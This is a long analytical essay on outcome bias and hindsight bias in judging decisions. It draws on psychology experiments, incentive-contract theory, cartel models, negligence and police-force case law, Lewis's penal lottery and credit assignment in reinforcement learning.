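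A probabilistic version of the fallacy is to conclude that a decision was probably poor because it ended badly and poor decisions tend to end badly. If the committee had begun with a probability of 0.9 that the surgeon's decision was sound, the death would have lowered it only to 0.072/0.092, or about 0.78. The committee could still correctly conclude that the decision was less likely to have been sound than it seemed before, and this weaker conclusion is enough to cast doubt on the experiments, since they compare average ratings after good and bad results. People who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would also give lower ratings after a bad result if they thought the decision maker knew something they didn't.

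Lipshitz's other reply seems right but incomplete. A psychologist can find out how much and when managers rely on results without taking a view on whether they should. But for anyone deciding whether to trust such judgements, the main question is whether they are biased.

### The same operation in three studies

Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions and reminded them to evaluate the thinking behind each decision. In one story, a 55-year-old man had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated both versions, with other cases in between, on a scale from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

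Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this online with 692 people and registered their main hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each participant read only one version, and about half read one in which the patient made the decision himself. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, included the physician's story in a survey of 2,058 Americans, who also read one version each. In both studies, as in the first, people rated the physician's decision higher when the operation succeeded.

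| Study | People rating the physician | Stated risk of death | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 20 | 8% | 0.85 | -0.05 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 345 | 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Toubia and colleagues | 2,058 | 8% if it succeeded, 2% if it failed | 1.66 | 0.88 |

The samples are large enough to leave no serious doubt that the effect exists, but it is less clear whether it is a mistake. The 8% in the story is an average over everyone who has the operation. The wording that Aiyer and colleagues used allows for the physician to know, from examining the man, whether he is in better or worse shape than the average patient. The reader doesn't know this, and could reasonably take the death as a sign that the man was a poor candidate for surgery.

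The size of the effect doesn't show whether readers were biased either. An unbiased reader might rate a decision 2 if they knew it was sound and -2 if they knew it was poor. If this reader started from the same probabilities as the committee, their average rating by Bayes' rule should be about 0.91 after a success and -0.07 after a death. That gap of almost a full point is slightly larger than the one Baron and Hershey found for this story. In the replication, the gap was 1.36 points when the physician had made the decision and 0.86 when the patient had. This difference is to be expected if readers assume that physicians know more than the story mentions. But there is another explanation, because some participants objected that the physician had no right to decide for the patient, and they raised ethical concerns more often when the operation had failed.

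Baron and Hershey also asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven still gave higher ratings after good outcomes, so they seem to have broken their own rule. Only 44 of the online participants said they definitely or probably should not take the outcome into account, perhaps because the study had just asked them to confirm whether the operation had succeeded. These 44 also gave higher ratings after success (1.71 on average) than after failure (0.96). Most of the other online participants thought they should take the outcome into account, so they were not breaking a rule of their own when they did.

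The Twin-2K-500 result is the hardest of the three to interpret, because the two groups were judging different decisions. People who read about a success were told that 8% of patients die, and people who read about a death were told 2%. Operating at a risk of 2% is the better decision, so if the outcome made no difference, the ratings should have been higher after the death. They were 0.78 points lower, which suggests that the outcome by itself has an effect of more than 0.78 points. However, a death is stronger evidence of an unsound decision when the stated risk is lower. In the committee's calculation, replacing 8% with 2% lowers the probability of a sound decision after a death from 0.48 to about 0.19. The survey therefore shows that people respond to outcomes, but we can't tell from it how much of the response is unjustified.

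Toubia and colleagues collected these data to test whether language models can imitate individual people. The imitations' ratings of the physician's decision were favorable in both versions and did not differ significantly between them. Their answers also favored accepting a risky vaccine far more than the real participants' answers did, and the researchers wonder whether this reflects greater trust in doctors.

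### Experiments that leave nothing to infer

In other experiments, Baron and Hershey did more to rule out legitimate reasons for using the outcome. Some participants in a pilot study had explained that a death reflected on the physician's skill as a surgeon, so the next version specified that hospital staff performed the operation, that the physician had no say in who performed it, and that the physician knew nothing relevant beyond what the reader knew. Baron and Hershey also excluded the ratings of anyone who said afterwards that outcomes should count. On a scale from -30 to 30, the remaining 29 participants still rated decisions 2.9 points higher on average when the outcome was good.

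That is a small difference. Four of the stories, about heart and liver surgery, had also appeared in an earlier experiment without these precautions. Their average gap was about 5 points in that experiment and 2.7 in this one. The two groups were small and made up of different people, so the drop may be due to chance. But it is consistent with the idea that part of the original effect came from reasonable inference and part did not.

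The outcome of a gamble reveals even less about the decision to take it. Baron and Hershey told 40 participants that a fair roulette wheel determined every result and that the person choosing knew nothing more than the participants did. In one case, a man could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his decision 7.5 on average when he took the gamble and won, and -6.5 when he lost. Across all such pairs, the gap was 9.9 points. Even when the man took the certain $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Hidden skill or information could not explain these differences, since everyone knew how the wheel worked.

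These participants all saw both results, and someone who reads the same story twice with different endings may conclude that the experimenter wants different answers. The last experiment avoids this problem. In it, 111 students in Baron's course on thinking and decision-making each imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. The ordinary deck was half red, and the mystery deck had an unknown composition. In two of the four conditions, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first, put the card back and switched to the ordinary deck. The students then decided whether to let the classmate make two more choices for them.

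If every composition of the mystery deck was equally likely at first, a red card raises the probability that the next card from it will be red to 2/3, and a black card lowers it to 1/3. A classmate who drew red should have stayed with the mystery deck, while one who drew black was right to switch. So the outcome is informative here, because the classmate who lost made the better decisions. But of the 29 students whose classmate won, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose, and only 1 became less willing. Of the 29 whose classmate lost, 3 became more willing and 12 less. About half in each group didn't change their minds.

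These two experiments are the best evidence that people give outcomes too much weight, although the participants were mostly students at one university. Baron and Hershey think people overextend the usually reliable rule that bad results come from bad decisions. Some may also believe that luck is a personal trait. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". The same tendency may exist outside the laboratory. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it.

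### Hindsight bias

If a file supported a risk of 8%, a committee member who says anyone could have seen it was 20% is showing hindsight bias. One who agrees that the risk was 8% but still marks the surgeon down for the death is showing outcome bias. A member can easily make both mistakes, overestimating how foreseeable the death was and also holding the death itself against the surgeon.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. As Baron and Hershey describe his experiments, he gave people scenarios and asked how probable various outcomes were. He told some of them what had happened and asked them to estimate what people who didn't know would say. Their estimates for the actual outcome were higher than those uninformed people gave. Hidden information can't explain the difference, because both groups read the same scenario and the question was about people who had only that scenario.

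In 1988 nobody had yet shown that hindsight bias distorts judgements of decisions, and Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities in their experiments to keep it out. In Kneer and Machery's bath stories, readers thought the accident had been more probable if the child drowned, which suggests that hindsight bias does distort these judgements. In most real cases nobody states the probabilities, so whoever judges the decision has to estimate them after learning what happened, as jurors do when they decide whether an accident was foreseeable.

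Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with legitimate learning. In the example of the two studies, the committee should raise its estimate of the patient's risk from 8% to 10% after he dies, because the 12% figure now has a probability of 0.75. It would be hindsight bias to think that the surgeon should have estimated 10% before he died.

### Hiding the outcome from the judge

The obvious remedy is to withhold the outcome from the judge. Warnings are not enough. Four of Baron and Hershey's students said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher average ratings to the decisions that turned out well. A committee that doesn't know whether the patient died can't show either bias, whether or not its members try to be fair.

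Blinding also deprives the committee of whatever legitimate evidence the outcome contains. If the file is complete, the committee loses nothing, because the outcome adds no evidence about the decision beyond what is in the file. With no file at all, it still loses surprisingly little when judging a single decision. If the committee must call each decision sound or poor without knowing any outcomes, it will do best to call them all sound, which is wrong 300 times in 1,000. If it knows the outcomes, it will do best to call a decision poor whenever the patient dies. It then wrongly condemns 56 sound decisions and misses the 240 poor ones that patients survived, for a total of 296 mistakes. Knowing the outcomes prevents only four mistakes in 1,000, and if the committee thinks condemning a sound decision is even 10% worse than missing a poor one, it would do better not to know them.

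It is hard to keep the committee from guessing the outcome. If hospitals review only deaths, every member knows the patient died, and only 48% of the decisions they see will be sound instead of 70%. Effective blinding therefore requires mixing in cases that went well. Whoever removes the outcome from the file also knows it, and may keep the details that now look important.

The experiments provide little direct evidence for blinding, because neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues included a group that never learned the outcome. Their results show a gap between ratings after success and ratings after failure, but not whether people are too generous to the lucky, too hard on the unlucky or both. It is therefore hard to say how a blinded committee's ratings would differ from those of an informed one.

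Emerson and colleagues (2010), cited by Aiyer and colleagues, sent peer reviewers versions of an invented manuscript that differed only in their results. Reviewers were more inclined to recommend publication when the results were positive. Some scientific journals now use Registered Reports, in which reviewers assess the question and the methods before anyone knows the results. This works well because a study's plan can contain nearly everything a reviewer needs, but few surgeons write a comparable plan before they operate.

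When the file is incomplete, the committee can first record a verdict without knowing the outcome. It then learns what happened and may revise the verdict, but only if it can say what the outcome suggests about the surgeon's information, her reasoning or the probabilities she used. "The patient died, so she probably saw the abnormal test result that is missing from the file" would be an acceptable reason, and someone could look for the test. Aiyer and colleagues mention Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions before asking for an evaluation. The hospital should still count the deaths among each surgeon's patients, because a hundred outcomes can reveal a habit of poor decisions that a blinded committee might miss in every file.

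## Paying, punishing and holding liable by results

A hospital that counts the deaths among a surgeon's patients over a hundred operations is trying to find out how she decides. An employer can be right to pay a bonus for success even if he already knows how the worker behaved, because the worker knew about the bonus when choosing how hard to work.

### A bonus for effort nobody sees

Suppose a worker succeeds at a task with probability 0.8 if she makes an effort and 0.5 if she doesn't. Effort costs her 3, in the same units as her pay, and her employer can't see whether she makes it. If he offers a bonus b for success, she can expect 0.8b - 3 with effort and 0.5b without. Effort is worth her while if

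0.8b - 3 ≥ 0.5b, which gives b ≥ 3/0.3 = 10

At a bonus of exactly 10 she is indifferent between making the effort and not, so he might add a little. The employer can do this calculation too, so once he has offered the bonus he can infer that she made the effort. A failure gives him no reason to change his mind, since 20% of her attempts fail even with effort. Yet after each failure he must withhold 10 from a worker who he believes did everything he wanted.

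Suppose he finds this unfair and starts paying the bonus after failures as well. She then gets 10 whatever happens and saves 3 by doing nothing, so she stops working and his reason for forgiving her is no longer true. He can forgive only some failures, but then he has to offer a larger bonus. If she expects him to forgive a fraction f of them, effort raises her chance of a bonus by only 0.3(1 - f), so the bonus must be at least 10/(1 - f) to keep her working, or 20 if he forgives half.

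In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls it surprising that the best contract looks as if the employer were inferring effort from the result, even though in the model he is already certain of it. He uses the result only to carry out a promise, whereas the hospital committee was only 70% sure of the surgeon and could change its mind after a death. The justification therefore works only for rules announced in advance, because a penalty he invents after seeing a failure cannot have given the employee a reason to work. Real employers are less certain, so for them a failure may also be evidence that someone was idle.

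### Which failures to excuse

Most people dislike having their pay depend on luck. Suppose the worker's satisfaction is the square root of her pay, minus 3 if she makes the effort, and she could get a satisfaction of 15 elsewhere. The employer cares only about averages. To make effort worthwhile for her, the square root of her pay has to be 10 higher after a success than after a failure, and to keep her in the job, it has to average 18. The cheapest pay that does both is 400 after a success and 100 after a failure, which costs the employer 340 on average.

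Holmström gives a general formula for the case of two effort levels:

1/u'(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 - f_L(x)/f_H(x)]

Here s(x) is the pay after result x, and u' is the extra satisfaction the worker would get from a little more pay. The probabilities of x with low and high effort are f_L(x) and f_H(x), and their ratio, f_L(x)/f_H(x), is called a likelihood ratio. The positive constants λ and μ are set so that the worker accepts the job and does the work. If a result is equally likely with low and high effort, the bracket is zero and she gets her basic pay. She gets more than that after results that effort makes more likely, and less after results that effort makes less likely. In the example, the ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for success and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for failure, so a failure moves her pay further from the basic amount than a success does.

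Now suppose the employer can tell why she failed. A power cut ruins the work 10% of the time, with or without effort. Other failures happen 10% of the time with effort and 40% without.

| Result | Probability with effort | Probability without | f_L/f_H | Best pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 365 |
| Power cut | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 324 |
| Other failure | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 83 |

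The average cost falls from 340 to about 333, because the worker carries less risk. After a power cut she gets her basic pay of 324, and after any other failure she gets 83, although the employer is equally sure in both cases that she made the effort. He can excuse power cuts because she can't cause more of them by being idle. If he also excused other failures because he trusts her, he would again be paying her without getting the effort.

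Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, established exactly when extra information improves a contract. Let x be the result, y the extra information and a the action. The information is worthless if the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

so that the action affects only the second, which doesn't contain y. Otherwise, both parties can do better by using y. This is the informativeness principle: an additional signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about the action beyond what the result already carries. As Holmström points out, it doesn't matter how noisy the signal is, provided that it costs nothing to obtain and use.

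Suppose locking the door makes a burglary less likely but has no effect on how much a burglar takes. A burglary is then some evidence that an insured householder left the door unlocked, but losing a painting rather than a radio is no evidence of greater carelessness. The householder should therefore pay a fixed deductible after any burglary, and the insurer should cover the rest of the loss.

The principle also supports comparing a worker with others who faced the same conditions, and many people think executives' pay should depend more on such comparisons than it does. If the whole industry had a good year, one company's profits are weaker evidence that its chief executive did well. But Holmström warns that removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions, and that colleagues whose pay depends on outdoing each other have less reason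 to help each other.

### When the employer can see the work

If the employer can observe effort directly, he no longer has to make the risk-averse worker's pay depend on success. He can pay her 324 when she makes the effort and nothing when she doesn't. Her utility from 324 is its square root, 18, and subtracting 3 for the effort leaves the 15 she could get elsewhere.

Any dependence on results would only cost him more. Suppose he raised the square root of her pay to 18 + d after a success and lowered it to 18 - 4d after a failure, which keeps the average at 18. Her pay would then average

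0.8(18 + d)² + 0.2(18 - 4d)² = 324 + 4d²

This cost is lowest when d is zero. With d = 2 it is 340, the same as when effort is hidden, so seeing her work saves him 16. Once he knows her effort, the result gives him no further information about it, so making her pay for a failure adds risk without increasing her reason to work.

The worker's dislike of risk is essential here. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that an employer gains nothing from monitoring a worker who is indifferent to risk. If the first worker were indifferent, he could offer her a bonus of 10 and reduce her basic salary to match. An employer who dislikes risk may also want her pay to vary between good and bad years, but then he is using it to insure himself.

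Watching everyone all the time is expensive. Holmström describes how an employer can spend less and still get useful information about effort, either by investigating only after a sufficiently bad result or by checking at random. Investigators who examine crashes but not safe landings may therefore be encouraging careful flying as well as looking where the evidence is best. Pilots who know that a crash will be investigated have a reason to follow procedure on every flight.

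### What the bonus doesn't measure

These calculations assume that the worker has one task and that the employer can measure its result. Suppose instead that she divides her time between selling, which is easy to measure, and looking after the firm's reputation. Holmström describes an extreme case in which reputation is essential but cannot be measured, and time spent on one task is taken from the other. The best bonus for sales is then zero, because any positive bonus would draw her away from looking after the firm's reputation.

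Wells Fargo, an American bank, set its branch managers demanding sales targets and measured their performance daily. Some managers opened accounts that customers didn't know about, which gave them excellent results by the bank's measure. The accounts earned the bank only about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. Holmström notes that firms use performance pay sparingly and keep most employees on fixed salaries. Firms can also influence employees by setting rules and deciding which jobs to give them.

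### Price wars without a culprit

Firms can also end up punishing others they know to be innocent. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm knows its own output but not the others'. All of them see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak.

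In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they stop restraining output, and each firm produces whatever is most profitable for itself given what the others are producing. This price war lasts for a fixed period, and then the firms resume the agreement. If they have chosen the trigger and the length of the price war well, the profit from secretly overproducing exactly balances the increased risk of starting a war. No firm cheats, and every firm can work this out, so the firms start a price war even though they know that weak demand caused the low price.

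Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks. Peace therefore lasts 40 weeks on average. Suppose each firm earns 10 in a peaceful week and 6 in a week of war, or 9.2 on average. If one firm cheated by overproducing and doubled the weekly risk to 5%, peace would last only 20 weeks on average. Cheating would then be profitable only if it added more than 0.8 to the firm's profit in each peaceful week. If the firms ignored low prices, any gain would make cheating profitable.

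The employer at least saves money when he withholds a bonus, whereas firms in a price war hurt themselves as well as each other. But no firm can do better by staying out of the war on its own, because the others are already producing more. Green and Porter acknowledge that their model's assumptions are restrictive, though they think American rail freight in the 1880s fit them well. Economists had traditionally seen a sudden price war as a sign that a cartel was breaking down or fighting off a new competitor. If Green and Porter are right, a price war can also help a cartel survive, and there may be no cheating firm for an outsider to find.

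### An expert whose client is watching

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that seeing the agent's action can do harm when the agent is an expert working for her reputation. In the cases so far, it has only helped. Imagine a fund manager who bets for or against a company that is equally likely to do well or badly. Half of all managers are able. An able manager always recognizes a company that will do well, but when a company will do badly, her impression is no better than a coin toss. Other managers' impressions are always coin tosses. The manager doesn't know which kind she is, and she wants her client to think she is able.

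If the client sees only whether the bet succeeded, she should follow her impression, and she will be right 5/8 of the time. A success raises the probability that she is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 1/3.

Now suppose the client can also see which way she bet, and expects her to follow her impression. If the company does badly, he learns nothing about her ability from either bet. If it does well, the probability that she is able rises to 2/3 if she bet for it and falls to zero if she bet against it, since able managers never miss such a company. Betting for the company can only help her, so she does it even when her impression is unfavorable. The client realizes this and learns nothing about her, and her bets are right only half the time.

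Showing the client an expert's bets but hiding the results would make matters worse. In Prat's model, only the fear of failure keeps experts from choosing whatever an able expert would be expected to choose. The more reliably the client can see consequences, the more of the expert's actions he can safely see. Prat notes that Sweden, which has an old and strong freedom of information law, withholds documents about a public decision until officials have carried it out.

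The temptation would disappear if able managers also recognized bad companies at least three times in four, and the client would then benefit from seeing the bets. Prat also cites research from 1992 in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professionals watched the pension funds more closely. That fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

Prat's result is consistent with Holmström's because Holmström's employer can commit in advance to how he will use the information, and Prat's client can't. Once the manager has bet, the client will always want to look at the information, so to get an honest bet the client has to arrange beforehand that he won't be able to see it.

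### Paying for accidents

Legal systems must decide whether someone who causes an accident should pay because of what happened or because of how they behaved. Suppose a haulage firm's trucks cause damage of 1,000 on 3% of trips if the drivers hurry and on 1% if they take care. Care costs the firm 5 per trip and reduces expected damage by 20, so it is worthwhile.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for whatever damage its trucks cause. A careful trip then costs it 15 on average, 5 for taking care and 10 for damage, and a hurried one costs it 30. Under negligence, the firm pays for damage only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a careful trip costs it 5 and a hurried one still costs 30. Either rule gives the firm a reason to take care. But if a careful trip is worth only 12 to the firm, it will make the trip under negligence and not under strict liability, even though the trip costs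 the firm and its potential victims 15 in total. Strict liability has the drawback that it gives other road users less reason to be careful, since the firm will compensate them.

Donald Wittman (1977), in *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability*, described a related choice between monitoring inputs and outputs. Police monitor an input when they fine drivers for speeding, whether or not anyone gets hurt, and courts monitor an output when they make drivers pay for crashes. Wittman emphasized the cost of each kind of monitoring. For the haulage firm, an inspector would have to watch 1,000 trips, while a court would have to deal with 10 accidents if the drivers are careful and 30 if they aren't.

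| Rule | When someone has to look | What they have to establish | Who bears the damage after a careful trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and fines | On every trip, or a sample | Whether the driver is careful | The victim |
| Negligence | After an accident | Whether the driver took reasonable care | The victim |
| Strict liability | After an accident | Whether the truck caused the damage | The firm |

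Negligence law considers both outcome and conduct. A court examines how a driver behaved only after an accident, much as Holmström's employer investigates only after a bad result, so a driver who hurries but hits nobody pays nothing. If there is an accident, the driver's liability depends on how they drove.

Monitoring outputs works badly if the people responsible can't pay. A haulage firm with assets of 200 loses at most 200 in an accident. Under strict liability, care costs it 5 + 0.01 × 200 = 7 per trip and hurrying costs 0.03 × 200 = 6, so it will hurry. Insurance can help if the insurer checks how the firm operates, but then the insurer is monitoring inputs. Inspection is also better when damage appears many years later or when nobody can trace it to its cause.

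### Keeping hindsight out of court

In a negligence case, jurors have to decide what a reasonable person would have done before the accident, even though they know it happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well people do this. Some participants took part in an imaginary administrative hearing and decided whether a city should take a precaution against flooding. Others read parallel evidence as mock jurors in a trial after a flood had damaged someone's property, and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. At the hearing, 24% of participants thought the precaution was justified, but 57% of the mock jurors found the city negligent. The mock jurors also judged the flood to have been more probable.

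A third group judged the case in hindsight with a procedure designed to counteract the bias, and its verdicts did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary hindsight group. The two main groups played different roles, which weakens the comparison between them. People may be more reluctant to spend a city's money on a possible flood than to compensate someone whose property has already flooded. But the difference in the groups' probability estimates suggests that sympathy isn't the whole explanation.

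If jurors often condemn reasonable decisions after an accident, negligence becomes more like strict liability, except that defendants can't predict when they will have to pay. A firm may then spend too much on precautions that do little to prevent accidents but will impress a jury.

American courts have gone furthest in avoiding liability for bad results when judging company directors. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that directors acted in good faith, were adequately informed and honestly believed they were serving the company. If a shareholder can't rebut that presumption, the directors aren't liable, however badly the decision turned out. A project that costs 10, with a 40% chance of returning 40 and a 60% chance of returning nothing, gains 6 on average. Shareholders who own shares in many companies should want it, but directors who had to pay for failures out of their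 own pockets would refuse.

The rule doesn't protect a careless process, even when the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Trans Union's directors were grossly negligent in approving a sale of the company after a meeting of about two hours, even though the price of $55 a share was well above the market price.

Judges do examine the decision itself when a police officer uses force. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts must judge an officer's use of force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, had hurried into a shop and out again when he saw the queue. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in, and Graham was injured during the stop. The police then learned that nothing had happened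 in the shop. Under the Court's test, that discovery can't make the force unreasonable, but what Graham and his friend told the officers at the time can count against the officers.

Some lower courts later also excluded much of what officers knew beforehand. In 2016, Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over suspected toll violations. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. He could not see inside, and two seconds later he fired the first of two shots that killed Barnes. The lower courts applied a "moment-of-threat" rule, which limited them to considering those two seconds. They ruled for Felix because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

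The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Courts must consider the events leading up to the shooting, such as the reason for the stop and what the two men had said and done. These events can favor either side. In an earlier case, the Court had found a shooting justified partly because the driver had been fleeing for the previous five minutes, sometimes at over 100 miles per hour.

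*Barnes* therefore lets judges consider more of the events before an officer used force, but not the outcome. The relevant facts are still those that the officer knew at the time. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether Felix's decision to jump onto the car should count against him. One appeals judge had already written that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been free to consider everything that came before it.

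Kamin and Rachlinski's result gives some reason to doubt that an instruction to disregard hindsight, like the one in *Graham*, will be enough. The business judgment rule guards against hindsight more reliably because judges applying it usually don't assess the merits of a decision at all. The rule also protects some bad decisions. That may be acceptable when shareholders can sell their shares, but someone facing a police officer has no comparable way to leave.

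### A lottery for failed attempts

Criminal courts generally punish attempted murder less severely than murder. The argument for bonuses doesn't easily justify this, because a court that convicts someone of an attempt has already established what he did and what he intended. In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis describes two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and equal effort. If one kills and the other misses, it is hard to see why the one who missed should get a lighter sentence.

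Lewis begins with an imaginary system in which a court openly makes everyone convicted of such an attempt draw lots for a harsh or a lenient punishment. If the odds are the same for everyone, each offender receives the same sentence in one sense, which is exposure to a risk. Lewis then argues that the actual system is, in words that Rock (2012), in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance Leaves Something Out*, quotes, a "disguised form of a penal lottery". The offender enters it by firing, and the path of the bullet decides whether he wins. Suppose murder carries 20 years and attempted murder 8, and each shot has a 60% chance of killing. Dee and Dum then both face

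0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 8 = 15.2 years on average

An obvious objection is that one man serves 20 years and the other 8, rather than both serving 15.2. Someone who believes offenders should get what they deserve will ask why the second man's sentence is shorter. Pomona College's *Punishment lottery*, notes from a philosophy course, reports this objection and a possible reply, that people who lose money in an ordinary lottery can't complain of unfairness because they chose to buy a ticket. Dee, one might say, likewise chose to shoot. But that reply shows only that the loser has no complaint, not why the winner deserves less punishment. Another class considered voting, where an equal chance of being allowed to vote would be a poor substitute for an equal right to vote.

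A student in Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2019* (2019) raised a cleverer objection. If equal risk is all that matters, the courts could just as fairly give the harsher sentence to those who miss. If we consider only Dee and Dum, it is hard to see how Lewis could answer this. But the reversal looks much worse when some attempts are more dangerous than others. Under the usual penalties, a marksman with a 90% chance of killing faces 18.8 years on average, and a poor shot with a 10% chance faces 9.2. Reversing the penalties would swap those figures, so the man who put his victim in greater danger would face the lighter average sentence. The reversal would also give anyone who missed a reason to shoot again.

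This gives the lottery a purpose, which another student in that class thought Lewis had not supplied. It matches the average punishment to the danger without a court having to estimate how dangerous the shot was. However, it is useful only when the court can't make that estimate. If witnesses and forensic tests show that the shot had a 90% chance of killing, the court could impose 18.8 years whether or not the victim died. For the same reason, the worker's pay stopped depending on results once the employer could see her effort.

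An employer who makes pay depend on luck has to compensate the worker for the risk, or she will leave. The state can make sentences depend on luck without the offender's consent. If offenders dislike risk, such sentences may even deter them as well as fixed ones would, with fewer years in prison overall. A government might find that attractive, but it doesn't show that the man who killed deserves the longer sentence.

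Courts may also treat success as important for the simpler reason that someone who succeeded may have tried harder, as the course notes from Pomona College suggest. Lewis rules this out for Dee and Dum by stipulating that they tried equally hard. According to the same notes, Lewis himself was undecided about whether the lottery is just. His defense is most convincing when nobody can tell how dangerous an attempt was, and least convincing in the case he starts with, where we know that the two men differ only in luck.

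## Separating an action's effect from luck

Lewis can say that Dee and Dum differ only in luck because he invented them. With a real action, we have to estimate how much of the result came from the action. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, call this the credit assignment problem. They have worked out which facts about later events can be used in the estimate without distorting it.

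### Value and advantage

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B every day. A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, and the weather then adds 10 or -10 with equal probability. The agent can't predict or affect the weather, and it currently chooses A half the time.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, give the standard definitions. The value of a situation, V(h), is the total reward the agent can expect if it acts as it usually does. The value of an action in that situation, Q(h, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a first and then acts as usual. The difference between them is the action's advantage:

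advantage of a = Q(h, a) - V(h)

In this example V is 0.5, so A has an advantage of 0.5 and B has an advantage of -0.5. These are averages over everything that might follow, so they are the same whether the day turns out sunny or rainy. The payoffs do depend on the weather. B yields 10 on a sunny day, while A yields -9 on a rainy one. Someone who saw only the payoffs would need about 800 days of each action to be reasonably sure that A was better.

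Many learning programs adjust the agent after each choice by comparing the payoff with a baseline, usually V(h). They make the chosen action more likely if the payoff was above the baseline and less likely if it was below, in proportion to the difference. Subtracting the same number after A and after B doesn't affect the comparison between them, and it usually makes the adjustments less erratic. But the agent in the example will still become more likely to choose B after every sunny day on which it chose B, and these mistakes cancel out only over many days.

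### When later information may enter the baseline

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) describes Alice, who is learning soccer and joins a game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is very good and scores the winning goal. A program that learned from the victory would make all of Alice's mistakes more likely. Before the game, Alice has no reason to expect more than a 50% chance of winning. Megan's skill becomes clear only later, but Alice's play doesn't cause it, so the baseline can legitimately include it. With Megan on the team, a win is likely anyway, so Alice should learn little from it.

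The general rule is a theorem. Let Φ be any information from after the action, and let V(h, Φ) be the average payoff given the history h and Φ. If Φ is independent of the action given h, subtracting V(h, Φ) from the payoff as a baseline introduces no bias, and the mean squared remainder is no larger than with V(h).

The weather meets this condition. The average payoff is 10.5 on sunny days and -9.5 on rainy ones, so the baselines compare as follows.

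| Action and weather | Payoff | Remainder, baseline V(h) | Remainder, baseline given the weather | Remainder, baseline given the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sunny | 11 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, rainy | -9 | -9.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, sunny | 10 | 9.5 | -0.5 | 0 |
| B, rainy | -10 | -10.5 | -0.5 | 0 |
| Mean square | | 100.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Once the baseline includes the weather, the remainder equals the action's advantage every day. This works because sunny days are equally common after A and B, so the program subtracts the same amount on average after either action, and the difference of 1 between them does not change.

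The last column shows how a baseline fails without independence. The total payoff predicts itself perfectly, so the remainder is always zero. The agent learns nothing from this baseline, even though it leaves the least noise of the three. A payoff of 11 can only have come from A, so subtracting the average for that payoff also subtracts A's contribution.

If Φ does depend on the action, a correction can remove the bias. Let π(a | h) be the probability that the agent chooses a, and P(a | h, Φ) the probability that it chose a, given what came later. The corrected remainder is

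payoff - [π(a | h) / P(a | h, Φ)] × V(h, Φ)

Suppose the weather adds nothing, and a lamp lights up after 75% of A's and 25% of B's. The average payoff is 0.75 when the lamp is on and 0.25 when it is off. Subtracting these averages without the correction leaves an average of 0.375 after A and -0.375 after B, so the gap between the actions shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The correction restores the gap to 1 but raises the mean squared remainder to about 0.42, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary baseline V(h), so the agent would do better to ignore the lamp. Mesnard and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected method can be noisier than the standard one.

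The correction is undefined if Φ rules out an action that the agent might have taken, because P(a | h, Φ) is then zero. In the extreme case, Φ is the action itself and rules out every other action. The total payoff in the weather example does the same, because each of the four payoffs identifies the action.

### Reasoning back from the result

Hindsight credit assignment, the method that Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced, asks how much more probable an action becomes once the result is known. By Bayes' rule,

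P(a | h, result) / π(a | h) = P(result | h, a) / P(result | h)

If the action made no difference to the chance of the result, both ratios are 1. Many older methods instead use the rule of thumb that an action gets more credit the sooner the reward follows it.

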